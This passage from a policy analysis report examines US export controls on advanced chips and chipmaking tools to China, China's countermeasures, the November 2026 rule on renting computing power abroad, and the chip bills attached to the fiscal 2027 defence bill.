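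McGuire cites a congressional investigation into how the gap affected sales. It found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that US firms could not freely supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. This is good evidence that allied firms took over some of the business US firms lost. But the three largest US toolmakers still sold more than $20 billion of tools in China in 2024, compared with over $11.5 billion for ASML and over $5.5 billion for Tokyo Electron.

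Sutter puts direct US exports that year at $4.2 billion, far below the $20 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same things, but they suggest that only about a fifth of US companies' sales to China appeared in US export statistics.

### The argument over pressing allies further

McGuire wants BIS to suspend the exemption for the 33 countries and restore it for each one that adopts fully equivalent controls. The United States took a similar approach toward Russia in 2022. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would give allies 150 days to match the US restrictions.

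Allied governments and the industry have several reasons to resist. Each major toolmaker gets about 40% of its revenue from China, which helps pay for research on the next generation of machines. CSIS warns that losing this revenue could eventually weaken the companies whose lead the controls are supposed to protect. Allied governments do not necessarily share the US view of competition with China, and they often object when US law applies to their companies' sales. They must also consider retaliation. CSIS suggests that South Korea might prefer to remain under the US rule because China would then have less reason to blame the South Korean government. Chinese firms also have more reason to develop their own tools if they cannot rely on foreign ones.

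McGuire replies that China wants to replace foreign tools anyway and will find it extremely hard. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market in 2023 and 14% of China's. He estimates that a plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make 90-nanometre chips, a technology from 2004. He argues that uneven rules are the worst outcome for US firms, because they lose sales and China still gets the tools.

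He is persuasive on servicing and parts, where US firms already bear the cost and allied firms undo much of the effect. His proposal to restrict every tool that handles 300-millimetre wafers is harder to defend. These tools also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so restricting them would put a large part of that 40% of revenue at risk. Chinese toolmakers' market share, though small, had more than doubled since 2020, and a sudden ban would leave them with far less foreign competition at home.

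### What Chinese plants can make

Sutter suggests that Congress ask BIS whether Chinese firms can make advanced chips at consistent quality and in the quantities China needs. The available evidence suggests that they can make some advanced chips, but fewer than China needs.

SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. It had expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but in December 2024 CSIS estimated its output at the low tens of thousands. In November 2025 McGuire reported that China still could not make anything more advanced at scale, and that its gap with the leading manufacturers had grown from two generations in 2019 to three. China's best AI chip had about 20% of the processing power of the best US one. That would fall to 4% by the end of 2027 if Huawei and Nvidia follow their published plans. These percentages compare single chips, and a buyer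 can make up part of the difference by using more chips.

Huawei's sales are also an unreliable measure of what Chinese plants can do. Huawei ordered some of its Ascend chips from TSMC in Taiwan through other design firms, until the US government told TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying AI chips to China. Huawei's high-bandwidth memory also came from abroad, mostly from Samsung.

The controls may hold China back less in memory. CXMT has no extreme ultraviolet machines, but Micron, the leading US memory maker, was competitive without them until at least 2025. In late 2024 CXMT was planning to mass-produce HBM2, a generation of high-bandwidth memory from 2016. The H20 uses the newer HBM3.

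China's position is much stronger in older chips. Sutter's Congressional Research Service brief of August 2026 reports that China made 34% of the world's mature chips in 2024 and could make more than 38% by 2030 or sooner. McGuire cites a much faster forecast of 47% by 2027. The brief finds that China still has important gaps in capability but is catching up in some areas. It also cites experts who say up to 80% of the technology carries over from one generation of chips to the next. This overlap is a reason to doubt that BIS can neatly separate tools for old chips from tools for new ones.

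### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS has also tried to limit the market for the advanced chips that China makes. In guidance issued in May 2025, it said that Huawei had probably broken US export controls in having its Ascend chips designed and made, so using them without BIS's permission could be a further violation. The guidance applies General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, use, service or otherwise deal in an item under US controls while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Sutter's timeline is too broad in describing the guidance as stating that "any use" of the chips violates the controls.

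A user's liability therefore depends on what it knew and whether it had authorisation. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know, so a company could hardly claim it did not know after such a public warning. The US government has little power to enforce the prohibition against Chinese firms inside China, but a company elsewhere that relies on US technology or banks has more to lose. McGuire wants BIS to apply the same prohibition to servicing, so that ASML's engineers would need a US licence to maintain machines in China's advanced plants.

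## China's countermeasures and the choices before Congress

China's government presses the United States to keep supplying chips and machines, even as Chinese firms try to replace them. Sutter's Congressional Research Service report covers this pressure in about a page, but the pressure helps explain several US decisions since 2025.

### How China applies pressure

China restricts exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some specialised chips, and of rare earth magnets, which manufacturers need for electric motors and many weapons. It dominates world production of all three, so US buyers cannot quickly find another supplier. Like BIS, the Chinese government controls exports mainly through licences, and officials can slow approvals when negotiations go badly and speed them up when they go well.

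Merger reviews give China leverage over individual companies. Large chip mergers often need approval from its competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, even if neither company is Chinese. A slow review can be enough to stop a deal. Sutter gives the example of Intel, which bid for Tower as part of its effort to move into contract chipmaking. Chinese delays effectively ended the bid.

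The authority can also approve a deal with conditions. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, the authority required it to let Chinese customers, distributors and manufacturers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors. In chip deals more generally, the authority has required companies to treat Chinese customers like any others, keep supplying them and report to it every six months.

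These conditions can require a company to make sales that US law forbids. Sutter adds that Chinese buyers could use the 2020 terms to stockpile chips before a new US control takes effect. In September 2025 the authority announced that Nvidia had violated the terms and therefore China's antimonopoly law. Sutter sees the announcement as an attempt to make Nvidia provide more advanced chips. Nvidia cannot do so without a US licence, so the pressure probably works mostly by giving the company another reason to lobby the US government.

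China's official warnings against the H20 are harder to interpret, because it seemed to be rejecting a chip its companies wanted. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the chip's security, and in August officials urged companies to avoid it. Sutter suggests that China might use these concerns to get technical disclosures and better chips. China was also reportedly asking the United States to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory. That request would fit a policy of self-reliance, since imported memory would help Huawei make AI chips, while imported H20s would compete with them.

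### The July 2025 bargain and the trade truce

In late May 2025, BIS told suppliers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms.

The US government gave up little by lifting the chip control itself, which it had only just imposed, but the precedent may have been more damaging. Sutter cites former officials who said that the United States had previously refused to trade national security decisions for commercial concessions. Lifting a chip control in return for magnets gave China more reason to restrict magnets again.

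The next bargain, the November 2025 truce that suspended the 50% ownership rule, also involved rare earths. The truce seems to have held back other controls that no published agreement covered. According to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 23, 2026. The administration had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with China.

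That restraint weakened in November 2026. Days before President Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen, BIS issued a major rule on renting chips abroad, and a week later it resumed listing companies. But all the newly listed companies were in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Sell or restrict?

Sutter reports a dispute over whether selling chips to China strengthens or weakens the US position. Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep depending on an American supplier, whose revenue pays for further research. They also argue that ending sales would leave the Chinese market to Huawei. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 decision by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's "4th best" chip.

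This case assumes that China will let its companies become dependent and that the United States could later use that dependence. China's magnet controls are good evidence that dependence can give a supplier leverage. They also show why the Chinese government would want to avoid becoming dependent itself.

Opponents of selling advanced chips to China point to its shortage of them. If Chinese plants cannot meet demand, each imported chip adds to the country's computing power. Opponents also argue that China's dependence on imported chips would be temporary, because it already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as its own become more capable. They assume that the US government can enforce its controls and that Chinese production will not catch up quickly.

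Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, traces much of the disagreement to different expectations about AI progress. If recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, can soon proceed without human help, the country with the most computing power might gain a decisive lead, and even a short delay for its rival would matter. Some supporters of strict controls add that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other opponents of strict controls expect more gradual progress, which would make long-term market share more important.

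Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two policy scenarios. In the transactional scenario, Chinese firms rent US computing power through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the US government enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws H200 licences.

| Policy | US-China gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
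|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement produces a larger gap at either rate of Chinese growth. Supporters of sales would object that the rate depends on the policy, because controls push China to build faster. But even if strict enforcement led to fast growth and sales led to slow growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies, and strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead in 2027. The case for selling therefore has to rest on benefits that the ratio doesn't measure, such as revenue or the ability to cut China off later.

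The ratio is also only a rough measure of who is ahead in AI, because data centres in the United States serve customers around the world and developers differ in how well they use their chips. Rhodium thinks neither policy is likely in pure form and expects the US government to follow an inconsistent middle course, partly from fear of Chinese retaliation.

Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the think tank CSIS, that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership. He recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Rhodium's figures fit this view if Chinese production grows quickly, since the gap under strict enforcement falls from 12 times to five times within three years. If production grows slowly, the gap keeps widening. Wessner assumes a long competition.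 Anyone who expects self-improving AI within a few years could accept that controls only delay China and still consider them worthwhile.

Events in 2026 give little support to the idea that sales create dependence. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Chinese companies still want the better chips. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. On the narrow question of computing power, the evidence favours restriction, but only if the US government can close the other ways of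 obtaining it.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing them. Export controls traditionally apply to the movement of goods, software and technology, so they are poorly suited to regulating computing power rented over the internet. Sutter lists "third-party computing" among the parts of the supply chain that remain open to China.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have narrowed this opening by controlling where advanced chips could go worldwide. It would have exempted the United States and 18 partner countries from licensing. Most other countries would have faced limits on the total computing power that each company could send them, with easier terms for approved data centres. BIS would have reviewed licence applications for China, Russia and North Korea with a presumption of denial. The rule would also have restricted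 Chinese access through cloud services and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Sutter describes the rule as rescinded, but BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) reported that by June 2026 US officials were also worried that Chinese firms had acquired banned chips through overseas subsidiaries.

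H.R. 2683, a bill before Congress, would be a more direct remedy because it would bring the renting of remote access to chips under export licensing. BIS instead used its existing power over the chips. Sutter's description of the bill, "to require remote access for export licensed trade," is too compressed to follow easily.

The BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council when announcing it, which was unusual. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

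BIS set the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 each. A Malaysian data centre that provided 500 H200s to a Chinese company would stay below the threshold. If it provided another 500 at a second site, and the two sites shared work as one system, the total would be about 15.8 million and the chips would need a licence. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule just by splitting a large cluster between linked buildings.

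The rule also covers chips that a data centre acquired for other customers and later transfers to this use. Data centres that already provide more than the permitted amount have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged. The new control also depends on what the supplier knows, the weakness Sutter identified in older rules. Suppliers may find it hard to recognise a Chinese customer that rents through an intermediary.

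BIS reduced its reliance on that knowledge in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a risk of diversion. Advanced chips going to these countries now generally need a licence unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. The controls can therefore affect ordinary customers in these countries as well as Chinese customers.

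On November 23 BIS also put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, on the Entity List with six linked firms. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China. The company has said its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for not listing it sooner, and Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the department's investigation. The listing restricts supplies to Megaspeed, but another company could take over its customers, so BIS also needs the broader rule.

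### What became of Sutter's options

Sutter suggested that Congress could bar the government from taking a share of profits in return for licences. She also mentioned the opposite option, allowing BIS to charge fees. A ban on licence payments alone might not stop the newer 25% charge on H200 chips, because the government collects it as a tariff. Press accounts of the main chip bills mention no provision on payments.

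The report's option of writing BIS's rules into law has made more progress. A statute would prevent an administration from easing a control on its own as part of a trade deal. But it would also be slower to change when a company designed a chip to get around it. The bills now before Congress would write some restrictions into law, but not all the BIS rules issued since 2022.

Sutter pointed to the annual reports that P.L. 119-34 requires as a means of oversight. These reports detail licences and BIS's checks on foreign users. The Nvidia and AMD licence records came out through the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee instead. Annual reports can reveal a pattern of approvals, but BIS may have approved sales of hundreds of thousands of chips before Congress reads the reports, so lawmakers who want to stop a sale need to hear about it earlier.

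The review Sutter suggested of uncontrolled parts of the supply chain has happened piecemeal. The November rule covers remote access and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign plants, and one of the pending bills concerns chipmaking tools. Her list also included joint research, open-source technology, materials and the training of Chinese staff, which have received much less attention.

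### The chip bills and the fiscal 2027 defence bill

The main proposal in 2025 was the GAIN AI amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have required exporters of advanced chips to certify that US customers had the first chance to buy them, that the sale would not create a backlog at home, that foreign buyers were not getting better terms, and that the buyer would not use the chips to compete with US companies outside the buyer's home market. Congress dropped the measure after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

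Three other bills are much closer to becoming law. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. The bill also covers remote access.

Trump has so far refused to allow sales of the Blackwell-based B30A to China, so the ban would mainly prevent him or his officials from reversing that decision. Which chips it covered would depend on how the final text defines a comparable chip, since Nvidia has already designed weaker Blackwell chips for China. H200 sales could continue unless Congress blocked them, so the bill is milder than Rhodium's strict scenario.

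Faisal reports that the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters track advanced AI chips after they leave the country, or monitor stocks of them. Nvidia has already announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips must use its software, which can track processors for US government audits. Tracking could reveal that a chip had moved from Singapore to China, but it would be less useful against remote access, because the chip stays where it is.

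The MATCH Act, which targets allied sales of chipmaking tools, has become less strict during negotiations. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current version would allow it with US permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so how readily BIS grants that permission would matter a great deal to the company.

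All three bills depend on the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July. That month Banks secured a place for the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate version. Also in July, Chow (2026) described China's objections to all three measures in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The chip restrictions also faced opposition in the United States, where Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to keep them out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

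On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three measures in the defence bill negotiated by the two chambers. The Business Times reports that his was the last approval needed and that the measures had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so they have a good chance of becoming law. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, which both chambers would have to pass before sending it to Trump.
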